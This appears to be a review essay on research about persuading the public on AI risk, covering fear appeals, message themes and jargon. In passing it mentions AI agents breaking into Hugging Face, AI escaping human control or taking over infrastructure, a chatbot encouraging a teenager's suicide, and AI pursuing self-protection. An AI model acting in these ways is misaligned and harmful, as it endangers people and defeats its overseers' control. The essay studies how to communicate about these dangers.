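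However, participants in their focus groups rarely connected a threat to their work with political action, though they cared a great deal about their work, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. A worker might therefore find a message about jobs the most compelling of the 18 but respond by signing up for a course rather than contacting anyone in government.

### Why both results can be true

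Suppose a woman rates AI's capability to destroy jobs at 4.5 on a five-point scale and its capability to cause extinction at 2.5. An article about extinction might raise her second rating to 2.8. An article about jobs can raise the first by at most 0.5, and probably changes it very little because she already agrees. If a researcher then asks which article would make her sign a petition, she picks the one about jobs. She has become more concerned about extinction, as in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, but ranks it below jobs, as most people did in the Seismic test.

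The two studies measured different things. Hoes and Gilardi compared people who read about extinction with people who read nothing, and found a change in belief. Trippenbach and colleagues had everyone compare extinction with other themes and recorded their preferences. Both studies found that present-day harms are easier for most people to accept.

Neither design shows which theme causes more action. A randomised trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, comes closer. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the March 2026 trial of 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different AI harms, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. According to the post, environmental harm scored 100 on the resulting index, jobs 58, relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter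 of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Extinction's low score fits the American ranking, but jobs did much less well in Britain. The Seismic test did not include the environmental theme, which won in Britain. A harm that scores 14 on the index is not necessarily a seventh as good at getting people to act as one that scores 100, because the gap between scores depends on how the researchers built the index. The petition figure covers everyone in the trial, so it does not show which harm produced the most signatures.

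*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, an earlier Manifund funding proposal from Social Change Lab, planned message experiments with eight conditions each. If the March trial also had eight, each group would have had about 430 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.19 SD between two harms. That might be enough to distinguish the effects of messages about environmental harm and extinction, but not to rank the harms in between.

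The post on LessWrong argues for leading with present-day harms, and its author is not always reliable on other people's research. It cites the Seismic Foundation as finding that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues describe that concern as holding steady at around 60%. The post's most vivid evidence is that PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest yet, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest, and the Pennsylvanians had a specific local project that they could stop.

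Research on climate messages shows that people can be wrong about what would move them, which is another reason to measure real behaviour. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people told researchers that gentle, polite messages would motivate them. But when the researchers tested adverts on 350,000 people, adverts that urged people to act worked better, especially with pictures of the effects of climate change. The climate test compared tones, not themes, so it does not suggest that messages about extinction would work better than messages about jobs in practice. However, the Seismic ranking is based entirely on people's judgements about what would move them, so the same doubt applies to it.

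### From alarm to support for regulation

A message may also change what people think about AI without much changing what they want done about it. In May 2024, researchers gave Americans a short definition of AI, followed by an article about its benefits, an article about its risks, or nothing more. Each article was a little over 400 words long and covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. The risk article mostly described problems close to present-day harms, such as surveillance and students who never learn to write.

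On seven-point scales, the risk article made people's expectations of AI's effects 0.80 points more negative and reduced their support for developing it further by 0.67. Support for federal regulation rose by only 0.21. The benefits article improved expectations by 0.40 points but had no detectable effect on support for regulation. Some people may already have wanted regulation, and others may not have trusted the government to handle it well.

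These effects may be inaccurate because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so it kept the kind of impatient people who were removed from the other groups. The groups may therefore no longer have been alike. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, and the article groups with 829 and 877.

The articles also covered several topics at once, so we can't tell which of them caused the effect, and the result doesn't show that present-day harms persuade better than extinction. In an earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021), a single sentence that mentioned both disrupted lives and the end of humanity reduced support for AI development only from 58% to 55%. But one sentence is much weaker than a full article, whatever its theme.

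The gap between alarm and policy matters especially to campaigners who talk about jobs or children in the hope of reducing catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale. Trippenbach and colleagues call this hope "spillover". For example, outrage over a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide could lead to mandatory safety testing, independent audits and legal liability for AI companies. Regulators could then apply the same powers to more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single environmental agenda.

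*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a British example. After a coroner found that harmful online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a teenager, public concern widened from bad posts to the design of the platforms. Britain's Online Safety Act followed, with duties that went well beyond the original case. This is only one success, though, and campaigns that stopped at a narrow fix are less likely to be cited as examples.

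Trippenbach and colleagues accept that spillover might not happen. Legislators could respond to the suicide case with only an age limit for chatbots, and the public might feel that the problem was solved. Coppock and Green found that a change in one attitude need not affect related ones, so a message about children may persuade someone to support age limits without making them any keener on testing the most powerful models. Campaigners who want those tests would have to ask for them and measure support for them directly.

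Communicators might not have to choose a single theme, however. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a message that moved from current problems to future catastrophe and worked with both conservatives and liberals.

### Why extinction messages might rank low

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages perform poorly: people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three explanations come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to messages about AI. Some of their own results can serve as a rough check on these explanations.

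The idea about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of mortality make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people will push away a message about extinction, but the theory does not clearly predict that. Someone who deeply distrusts technology companies could defend that view by becoming more hostile to AI. The evidence for the theory is also disputed, since Many Labs 4, a multi-laboratory replication project, failed to reproduce one of its classic findings.

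Messages about weapons of mass destruction don't fit this explanation well, because they also bring mass death to mind and still did better than messages about inequality or mental health. Public interest in AI-related suicides doesn't fit well either. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose too. Trippenbach and colleagues use this as evidence that concrete stories engage people, but it also shows that people will read about death. Searches follow the news, though, so they are poor evidence of what would hold people's attention without news coverage.

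People may doubt warnings about sudden change because they underestimate exponential growth. Suppose some ability of AI systems doubles every four months. In three years it doubles nine times and becomes 512 times as great (2⁹). Someone who expects every four months to add the same amount as the first would predict only a tenfold increase (1 + 9). Experiments since the 1970s have shown that even well-educated people make this kind of mistake.

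Misunderstanding exponential growth matters most when a message relies on rapid growth, such as one about AI systems that improve themselves within months. It matters less when a message describes losing control of AI without giving a timetable. To test whether this misunderstanding explains why the extinction message ranks last, researchers could add a clear account of doubling to one version and leave it out of another. If people understood growth better but still ranked the message last, something else would explain the low ranking.

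Lack of personal reference is the most plausible of the three explanations, but the research behind it is mainly about memory. People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, but that does not mean they find it more persuasive. The Seismic results also suggest that a message does not have to be about the reader's own life. People without children ranked the theme of children second, and people aged 65 and over, many of them retired, responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children. They may have been thinking of their families. In the Social Change Lab trial, concern for others and a sense that the harm was arriving now both helped turn worry into action, according to the LessWrong post.

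Trippenbach and colleagues raise a possible counterexample to their explanation. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though no viewer had lived through one. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many had experienced the Second World War. This is reasonable, but it makes the explanation less about extinction and more about whether people have seen anything like it. When the Seismic test took place, AI agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face. Repeating the test with loss-of-control messages that mention the break-in would show whether a precedent helps.

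A simpler explanation, which doesn't require a special aversion to death, is that people rank extinction low because they doubt it will happen. As this explanation predicts, Hoes and Gilardi found lower ratings for both the likelihood of existential harm and AI's capability to cause it. People may also believe a warning but see nothing they could do about it. None of these studies changed one possible cause while holding the others constant, so we can't tell from them how much each contributes.

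### Making a distant risk feel close

Psychological distance is how far removed an event feels from a person's own life. An event can feel distant because it lies in the future, happens far away, affects other people or seems unlikely. Extinction from AI can seem distant in several of these ways, while a threat to the reader's own job may not seem distant in any of them. Choi (2023) found some direct evidence that time matters. People saw more risk in AI when they read that its effects would arrive soon than when they read that they were further off.

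A writer can make a future danger easier to imagine, even though they can't change when it will arrive. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write stories about their own lives in a possible future. The system has not yet been applied to AI risk, so the results are only analogous.

Participants fill in a form about their circumstances. One part of the system uses the answers to write an opening, a second works out how the event would affect that person, and a third turns both into a plot. The participant then continues the story, and whenever they pause, a fourth part suggests a few words that they can accept or ignore. The system mostly supplied concrete detail, while participants supplied their own point of view and emotions.

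The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding. In the personalised story, participants had to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training such doctors. A second group read a story about a girl cured of cancer by immunotherapy. A third group used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, had the same design but was about a cyberattack on satellites. The table gives the effects of the personalised stories in standard deviations.

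| Topic | Compared with | Effect on closeness | Effect on policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Written story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attack | Written story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite attack | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The effects on closeness were almost the same for both topics, and they held even among people with a low opinion of AI. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. In the science experiment, the written story was about a stranger who got better, while the personalised one was about the participant being unable to get care. Participants in the personalised group also spent about six minutes writing, which takes more effort than reading.

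Attitudes to policy moved much more for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security divides people less along political lines. But they also measured attitudes differently, using two questions in the first experiment and seven finer scales in the second, partly to leave more room for answers to rise. Either the new topic or the new questions could have produced the larger effect.

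Among people who knew little about science funding, the personalised story improved attitudes by 0.32 SD compared with the written story, but it had almost no effect among those who knew more. If the same holds for AI, personalised stories would have the most effect on people who have not followed the subject.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also estimated how much of the change in attitudes came from feeling closer to the risk. They estimated that this closeness raised support for science funding by 0.33 SD compared with unrelated writing. The whole effect was only 0.10 SD, so if that estimate is right, other influences reduced support by about 0.23 SD. But closeness may have contributed less than they estimated. They randomised who wrote which story but not how close people felt, and people who already supported science funding may simply have found the topic more relevant.

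Participants could easily use this method to write about losing their own jobs to AI, but extinction would be harder. A participant could describe the weeks in which hospitals, banks and power stations stopped responding to the people who ran them, but would have to stop before extinction itself. The story might make the danger feel closer, but the participant could still think it very unlikely.

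## Fear, hope and the promise of a remedy

A warning that makes a danger feel close is likely to frighten people too, and researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether fear helps. In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students one of three lectures on tooth decay, and the mildest changed their dental habits most. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach said that people who hear a frightening message may stop paying attention, turn on the speaker, or avoid the subject by forgetting the message or playing down the threat. In many later experiments, though, the more frightening message was more persuasive, so theorists had to explain both results.

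### The extended parallel process model

*Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some frightening messages fail. The model builds on the psychologist Howard Leventhal's idea that a frightened person can try to control either the danger or the fear.

In the model, readers first judge the threat, both how bad the outcome would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems minor, they lose interest and the message has no further effect. If it seems serious, they feel afraid and go on to judge efficacy, meaning whether the proposed response would reduce the danger (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out themselves (self-efficacy).

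Frightened readers try to control the danger if they believe in the recommended response, for example by looking for information or making a plan. Otherwise, they try to control their fear. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a 2026 paper on college students, gives avoidance, rejecting the message and minimising the threat as examples of controlling fear. A frightening message can therefore backfire if it doesn't explain how to reduce the risk, according to ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to the theory from an American research consortium.

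Suppose a nurse reads that advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone. If the article ends there, then according to the model she will try to calm herself down, perhaps by deciding that the experts are exaggerating. If it ends by asking her to write to her senator in support of independent testing, she has something to do, but she also has to believe that the senator will listen, that Congress will pass a law and that the tests would catch a dangerous system. A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it regardless of what others do, but an ordinary reader has no similar way to protect herself from AI. A writer may therefore find it easier to convince her that she can send the letter than that it will help.

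Witte and her colleagues later turned the model into a questionnaire for health workers, who subtract a person's threat score from their efficacy score:

Score = efficacy − threat

A positive score suggests that the person will try to control the danger, and a negative score that they will try to control their fear. If the nurse rates the threat at 3 out of 5 and the efficacy of testing at 4, she scores 1. If an article raises her threat rating to 5 without mentioning testing, her score falls to −1. A more frightening article therefore needs a more convincing remedy to keep the score positive.

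The model is hard to test after the fact because a defender can always attribute a frightening message's failure to low efficacy and its success to high enough efficacy. To test it, researchers have to vary the threat and the remedy separately and predict beforehand which combination will fail.

### What the pooled experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples, with 27,372 people, from studies that compared a frightening message with a milder one or with none. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) pooled 158 such comparisons, with 19,736 people. It counted only intentions and behaviour, not attitudes, and recorded what each message claimed about the remedy. The two analyses overlap heavily, since Dolores Albarracín worked on both and the later search added only 15 comparisons.

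The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A positive number means that people moved towards what the message recommended.

| Messages | Analysis | Effect | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frightening messages | Tannenbaum and colleagues | 0.29 | 248 |
| With a statement about efficacy | Tannenbaum and colleagues | 0.43 | 92 |
| Without one | Tannenbaum and colleagues | 0.21 | 154 |
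| High fear compared with moderate fear | Tannenbaum and colleagues | −0.05 | 21 |
| All frightening messages | Bigsby and Albarracín | 0.31 | 158 |
| Claiming that the remedy works | Bigsby and Albarracín | 0.35 | 81 |
| No claim about whether it works | Bigsby and Albarracín | 0.18 | 60 |
| Casting doubt on the remedy | Bigsby and Albarracín | 0.23 | 17 |
| Environmental and social topics | Bigsby and Albarracín | 0.06 | 11 |

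Frightening messages worked on average, and they worked about twice as well when they included a statement about efficacy, which supports that part of Witte's model. Messages without such a statement still had a positive effect (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.29), rather than backfiring as the model predicts. Even messages that cast doubt on the remedy they recommended, such as an HIV warning which added that condoms can fail, had a positive average effect.

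The tooth-decay result does not generalise either. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening had no clear effect. But that finding comes from only 21 samples, and its interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest benefit or a modest harm is still possible.

Bigsby and Albarracín found that only claims about response efficacy, meaning that the recommended action would work, made a difference. Telling people that they could carry out the action had no detectable added effect. If the same holds for AI, a campaigner who wants people to write to legislators should use an extra paragraph to explain why independent testing would reduce the danger, rather than how easy the letter is to write. The evidence for separating the two beliefs is limited, however. In most of the experiments that varied efficacy, researchers changed both kinds of claim together. Only Wurtele and Maddux, in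 a 1987 study with about 40 people in each comparison, varied them independently.

Messages with and without a remedy also differed in other ways, such as their subject, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.21 may not be entirely due to the remedy. Experiments that vary the remedy within one study avoid this problem, but their results are mixed. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, an antismoking study with almost 280 people per comparison found an effect of 0.81 with a strong efficacy message and −0.01 with a weak one. A much smaller study on tetanus vaccination found 0.52 with an efficacy message and 0.59 without.

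### Whether fear can still backfire

In the University of Illinois's *There is something to fear* (2015), Albarracín said there are "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. That is true of the average effect for each kind of message she and her colleagues examined, but it is too strong as advice about any single message. About 85% of the variation among their samples reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, and many individual effects were negative. In one study of people with bulimia, a frightening message had an effect of −0.60 when efficacy was low and 1.40 when it was high, as Witte would predict. Each comparison had only 22 people, so the study is weak evidence.

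Most of these experiments were also poor tests of avoidance, one of the main reactions the model predicts, because participants generally saw the whole message.

A 2013 analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, cited by Bigsby and Albarracín, applied stricter standards of evidence. Across eight comparisons, it found an effect on behaviour of only 0.11, which was not significantly different from zero. Messages can also frighten people without changing their behaviour much. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) found that messages about dangerous driving frightened people a great deal, with a correlation of .64 between seeing the message and reporting fear. But Bigsby and Albarracín put the effect of driving messages on intentions and behaviour at just 0.13 SD.

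The stakes in an extinction warning are obvious, but the reader's own risk usually isn't. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, messages that stressed only severity improved attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour (interval −0.08 to 0.42). Messages that also stressed the audience's own susceptibility did affect behaviour (0.24 to 0.63). A writer may therefore need to spend as long explaining why loss of control could happen to the people reading as describing how terrible it would be. None of the predictions that Tannenbaum and colleagues drew from terror management theory held up, which gives no support to Trippenbach and colleagues' idea that people push away reminders of death.

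About 80% of the messages in the 2022 analysis concerned health, and most participants were young women. The effect for environmental and social topics was only 0.06 SD. These topics are closer to AI because an individual can do little about them alone. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no significant difference between topics, so the low figure could be partly chance, but it is still a better starting guess for AI than 0.3 SD.

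### An Oxford experiment on AI risk

Johanna Roniger tested fearful and hopeful messages about AI for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or people lost control of them. The fear article covered only these risks. The hope article gave more space to promising work on reducing them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

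Participants then rated the risk on a seven-point scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high". The fear article raised ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. In groups of about 300 people, 2% of the control group (roughly 6 people) and 9% of those who read the fear article (roughly 27) called the existential risk extremely high. The share who called it extremely low was a third as large among readers of the fear article as in the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in "extremely high" ratings is about 3 to 11 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Still, more than nine in ten people who read the fear article chose a lower rating.

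However, readers found the fear article less credible. In Roniger's analysis, the fear it aroused raised perceived risk, while its lower credibility reduced perceived risk. An equally frightening but more credible article might have had a larger effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hope article increased support slightly more than the others, but the differences were not significant, and a study with groups of 300 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 SD or more. Support was higher among people who felt more afraid and among people who thought regulation would work. Those who had read the hope article were more likely to think it would work. Both findings fit Witte's model, in which fear and a credible remedy work together.

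The fear article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other articles did. People were more likely to favour the pause if they felt afraid and less likely to if they felt hopeful. Women and older people also supported it more. The fear and hope articles both slightly increased people's intentions to read more about AI risk and to start a conversation about it within six months. Roniger reports no such increase for the mixed article, although it contained some of each.

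The fear article raised support for regulation and for a pause even though it offered no remedy, which is direct evidence against the backfire prediction. But the survey itself may have contributed to this result. Roniger suggested two possible remedies by asking about a federal agency and a moratorium just after the article had frightened readers. Someone who read the same article online would have had to think of a remedy without help.

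Roniger used only one article for each emotion, so other features of the articles may explain the differences. The hope article, for instance, told people about safety work they may not have known about. That information could have convinced them that regulation would work, whether or not they felt hope. She wrote all three articles herself to keep them comparable and asked readers which emotions they felt, partly to separate the effect of emotion from that of everything else in the text.

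Asking about emotions does not fully solve the problem, because Roniger could randomise only which article people read. People who already thought AI was dangerous may have been more likely both to feel afraid and to want a pause. Roniger also measured many outcomes, including the perceived likelihood of existential and large-scale harm within five and ten years. She says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, which increases the risk of false positives. She took the wording of her policy questions from polls conducted in 2023, well before the AI incidents of 2026.

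Researchers could test Witte's model on AI with four groups that read a mild or a frightening warning, each with or without an explanation of how independent testing would reduce the danger. The quantity of interest is how much more the frightening warning achieves when the explanation is there:

Interaction = (fear − mild, with remedy) − (fear − mild, without remedy)

The interaction estimate's standard error is √(4/n) in SD units, with n people per group, because it combines four averages. If the true interaction is 0.22 SD, the gap between 0.43 and 0.21 in the health research, a study needs about 650 people per group, or 2,600 in all, to detect it with 80% power. That is more than twice as many as Roniger had. It also assumes that the remedy matters as much for AI as it does for health.

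Negative messages about AI's energy use also increased support for regulation in an online experiment reported by Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa. The same messages reduced support for subsidies, and it made little difference whether they came from a scientist or a journalist. Energy use is a present-day harm with familiar remedies, so this result is weaker evidence about how people respond to messages about extinction.

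Making people more afraid may not help if they already see the danger. Roniger noted that Republicans perceived more risk from AI but supported regulating it less. A writer addressing them probably needs to offer a remedy they would trust more than a new federal agency.

### Dire and hopeful messages about climate change

Climate campaigners have argued about fear for longer. Critics of doom-laden messages often cite a 2011 experiment by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, in which 97 American students read an article about global warming that ended with either devastation or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is fair became more sceptical of global warming after the bleak ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one. Feinberg and Willer argued that the suffering of innocent people conflicts with belief in a just world, and that doubting the science is one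 way to keep that belief.

This explanation differs from Witte's, but the first experiment can't distinguish between them because the hopeful ending also offered a remedy. A second experiment used a word task to strengthen or weaken people's belief in a fair world before they watched a frightening video. The result again supported the fair-world account, but with only 45 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than 0.8 SD. If the account is right, it should also apply to AI, since extinction would kill children along with the people who built the systems.

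Hopeful messages also carry risks. In 2016 Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found that people who read about progress in cutting carbon emissions were less motivated to act on climate change than people who read a pessimistic message. In *Wages of Fear*, McQueen (2018) argues that campaigners have turned from fear to hope too readily. She thinks fear appeals about climate change have more strengths than their critics admit, and that advocates of hope have not acknowledged its dangers. Roniger's finding that hopeful readers were less supportive of a pause is consistent with these concerns about hope.

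A much larger study suggests that the best emotional tone depends on the outcome. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a test of 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Bleak facts meant to arouse negative emotions raised people's willingness to share climate information the most, by 12.1%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. None of the interventions increased people's effort on a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several reduced it. A frightening post about AI might likewise spread widely without getting its readers to do much else.

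### Letters from the future

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tried to get the benefit of such letters without asking participants to write them. They recruited American parents of children aged 15 or under and showed them two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. A control group read a neutral report. A second group read the same content as letters from an unnamed person in the future. Parents in the third group gave their child's name, age and location, chose a picture of the child as an adult, and read letters an AI model wrote as if from that child.

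Letters from the parent's own child worked no better than letters from a stranger. Both kinds made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, by 0.54 points for the child's letters and 0.63 for the stranger's. Support for a package of climate policies barely changed, by −0.05 points on a seven-point scale after the child's letters (95% interval −0.25 to 0.14) and −0.01 after the stranger's (−0.20 to 0.18). Parents could also give a $0.50 bonus to a tree-planting charity. Donations were three or four percentage points higher after the letters, but both intervals included zero.

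One possible reason is that the letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. Parents who thought that future unlikely were less supportive of the policies, so this loss of confidence may have cancelled out the gain in empathy. Powdthavee and colleagues found this pattern in an unplanned analysis and did not randomise parents' beliefs about the future, so this is only a plausible explanation. It resembles the problem of low efficacy in Witte's model, because a parent may care more about people in 2050 and still doubt that any policy will save them.

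The study compared the letters with a report that contained the same facts, so both may have raised support, with the letters doing no better than the report. The 63-country test also differed in that its participants wrote letters themselves, while these parents read machine-written ones, and people may find their own reasons more convincing than a machine's.

The letters may also have lost more readers than the report did. Of the 2,422 parents who passed the quality checks, the analysis kept only the 1,654 who opened both versions of the future: 659 in the report group, 515 in the stranger group and 480 in the child group. If the three groups started out equal, about 82% of parents in the report group opened both versions, compared with 64% in the stranger group and 59% in the child group. This undermines the comparison, because the parents who stayed with the letters may have been unusually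 interested in the subject. It also suggests that an emotional, personal format may not keep people reading.

Stories about AI risk had a more encouraging result, though only for concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories and rated their concern before and after. Concern rose after every story, possibly in part because people answered the same question twice. It rose significantly more after stories about identifiable victims than after stories about harm to people in general, and the repeated question doesn't explain that difference because both groups answered it twice. The post attributes the difference to vividness, but one of its captions says the stories about individuals were less vivid.

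## Loaded and technical words

A reader might skip an article headlined "Doomers warn that misaligned superintelligence is an existential threat" for several reasons. She may not know what "misaligned" means, "superintelligence" may remind her of *The Terminator*, "doomers" may make the article look like a quarrel between two camps, or "existential threat" may sound like an attempt to frighten her. Defining "misaligned" might help with the first problem, but it would do little for a reader who has already decided that the writer is on the other side.

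### Words that readers do not understand

In AI research, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend it to have. Most people know the word from car wheels or politics, so they may misunderstand it without noticing. Other terms are obscure even to specialists. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as protecting themselves.

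The public seems to understand some terms differently from researchers. The Sentience Institute asked American adults when they expected various kinds of AI, without defining the terms. The median answers were two years for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Many researchers use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean roughly the same thing.

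Unfamiliar words can also put people off by making a text feel hard to read. Psychologists call ease of reading processing fluency, and think people who struggle with a text often transfer their annoyance to its subject. Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, tested this on 650 Americans, who read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. One version of each paragraph contained ten technical terms, and the other replaced them with short explanations. For example, the plain version of the surgery text replaced "motion scaling and tremor reduction" with a description of programming that makes the robot's movements more precise and less shaky.

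On a seven-point scale for ease of reading, people rated the text with jargon 4.57 and the plain text 5.27, a difference of about 0.7 SD. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, a 2020 paper by Hillary Shulman and colleagues on the same participants, found that jargon also reduced people's interest in science and their sense of understanding it. Shulman thinks difficult words make readers feel they don't belong, according to Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* (2020).

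Half of the participants could see definitions by moving the mouse over underlined terms, which made no detectable difference to how easy they found the text. This doesn't show that explaining a term within the sentence is useless, because participants had to look up the definitions themselves and the researchers did not measure comprehension. The plain version of the text replaced the terms with the same definitions. A writer who wants to mention alignment could likewise write "getting AI to do what we intend".

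It is less clear that jargon makes a message less persuasive. Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues found that plain wording raised ease of reading by 0.70 points, and that each extra point of ease went with 0.29 points less resistance, which included feeling pressured. Multiplying the two gives an indirect reduction in resistance of about 0.2 points. But the researchers randomised only the wording, so the link between ease and resistance is a correlation. People who find science easy to read may already have been friendlier to new technology, which would make the estimate too high.

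By the same kind of calculation, jargon made the technologies seem slightly riskier. That is bad for someone promoting surgical robots but might help someone warning about AI. Shulman and Bullock (2020), in *Don't dumb it down*, tested warnings on 393 Americans at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Jargon made messages about flood risk and emergency policy harder to read, but not messages about COVID-19. They argue that people who urgently want information put up with difficult words. Readers who already worry about AI might do the same, but most people a campaigner wants to reach aren't already worried.

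Shulman and Bullock's estimates do not fully support their conclusion that jargon weakened the two less urgent messages. Jargon made the flood message harder to read, which reduced its credibility by 0.16 points. But across all three topics, jargon also raised credibility by 0.35 points for reasons unrelated to difficulty, perhaps because technical words make a writer look expert. Adding the two figures gives a rough net gain of 0.19 points.

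Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, help explain why jargon can impress people who don't understand it. In nine experiments with 6,698 people, they compared complete explanations with circular ones, such as the claim that crushed candy gives off light because crushing it produces light. When jargon replaced plain words, satisfaction rose by 0.40 points for circular explanations but fell by 0.39 for complete ones. Jargon made both kinds harder to understand. Readers apparently assumed that the technical terms filled the gap in a circular explanation. Even made-up terms had this effect, which shrank once people tried to explain the subject themselves.

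The claim "Advanced AI is dangerous because it will be misaligned" is nearly circular. A reader may accept it until a friend asks her why the AI would be misaligned.

*Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* reports an online study of 1,192 people in which readers of plainer text thought better of the author's integrity and goodwill. Some researchers worry that readers of an easy text may become overconfident and stop consulting experts, but the study did not find this effect.

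### Words that bring films to mind

Readers can also understand a word and still picture the wrong thing. "Superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every area, but for many people the closest example is a film in which a conscious, hateful machine turns on its makers. They may then reject the film's plot rather than the writer's argument, which doesn't require the machine to be conscious or hateful.

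Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, and many complained that popular stories about AI, including science fiction, mislead the public. These are expert opinions about other people's reactions. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested reactions directly in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, showing 1,936 Americans different combinations of texts and pictures in March 2020. The pictures included Skynet and Ultron, the evil machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, and real virtual assistants and robots.

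The film pictures had no overall effect on support for AI, but their effect depended on the accompanying text. On a scale from 0 to 4, support was lowest (2.22) when the film villains appeared with the sentence about disrupted lives and the end of humanity. It was highest (2.70) when pictures of Siri and Alexa appeared with a sentence about social progress.

That gap probably exaggerates the effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups with about 120 people each. Chance alone would typically have produced a gap of about 0.3 points. The interaction between text and pictures was statistically significant, though, so some of the difference is likely to be real. Here the film villains seem to have strengthened a warning, but the experiment tested pictures rather than words and did not measure whether people found the warning silly.

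In the first study of *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021), 397 people, mostly British, each rated one of ten terms for software that makes or supports decisions. They rated "artificial intelligence" as more humanlike than most of the other terms, and as harder to control than a "computer", a "computer program" or a "robot". The choice of term accounted for 14% of the variation in ratings of controllability. But it had no clear effect on whether people thought the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as diagnosing illness.

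In the second study, 622 people read about a system, or a human manager, that assigned work to an employee or evaluated his performance. They thought this was fairer, and trusted the system more, when it was called an "algorithm" rather than "artificial intelligence". The term had no detectable effect on answers to a longer set of questions about whether the procedure was just. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings for fairness and trust when the system evaluated performance, but the least favourable when it assigned work. Each combination of term and task had only about 44 people, so these differences are uncertain.

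People considered robots easier to control than artificial intelligence and trusted them more, even though "robot" is probably the word on the list most associated with films. This is hard to square with a simple theory that film associations make a word more frightening. Perhaps people pictured a factory arm that could be switched off. The studies took place before ChatGPT made AI part of many people's daily lives, so people may now picture something quite different when they read "artificial intelligence".

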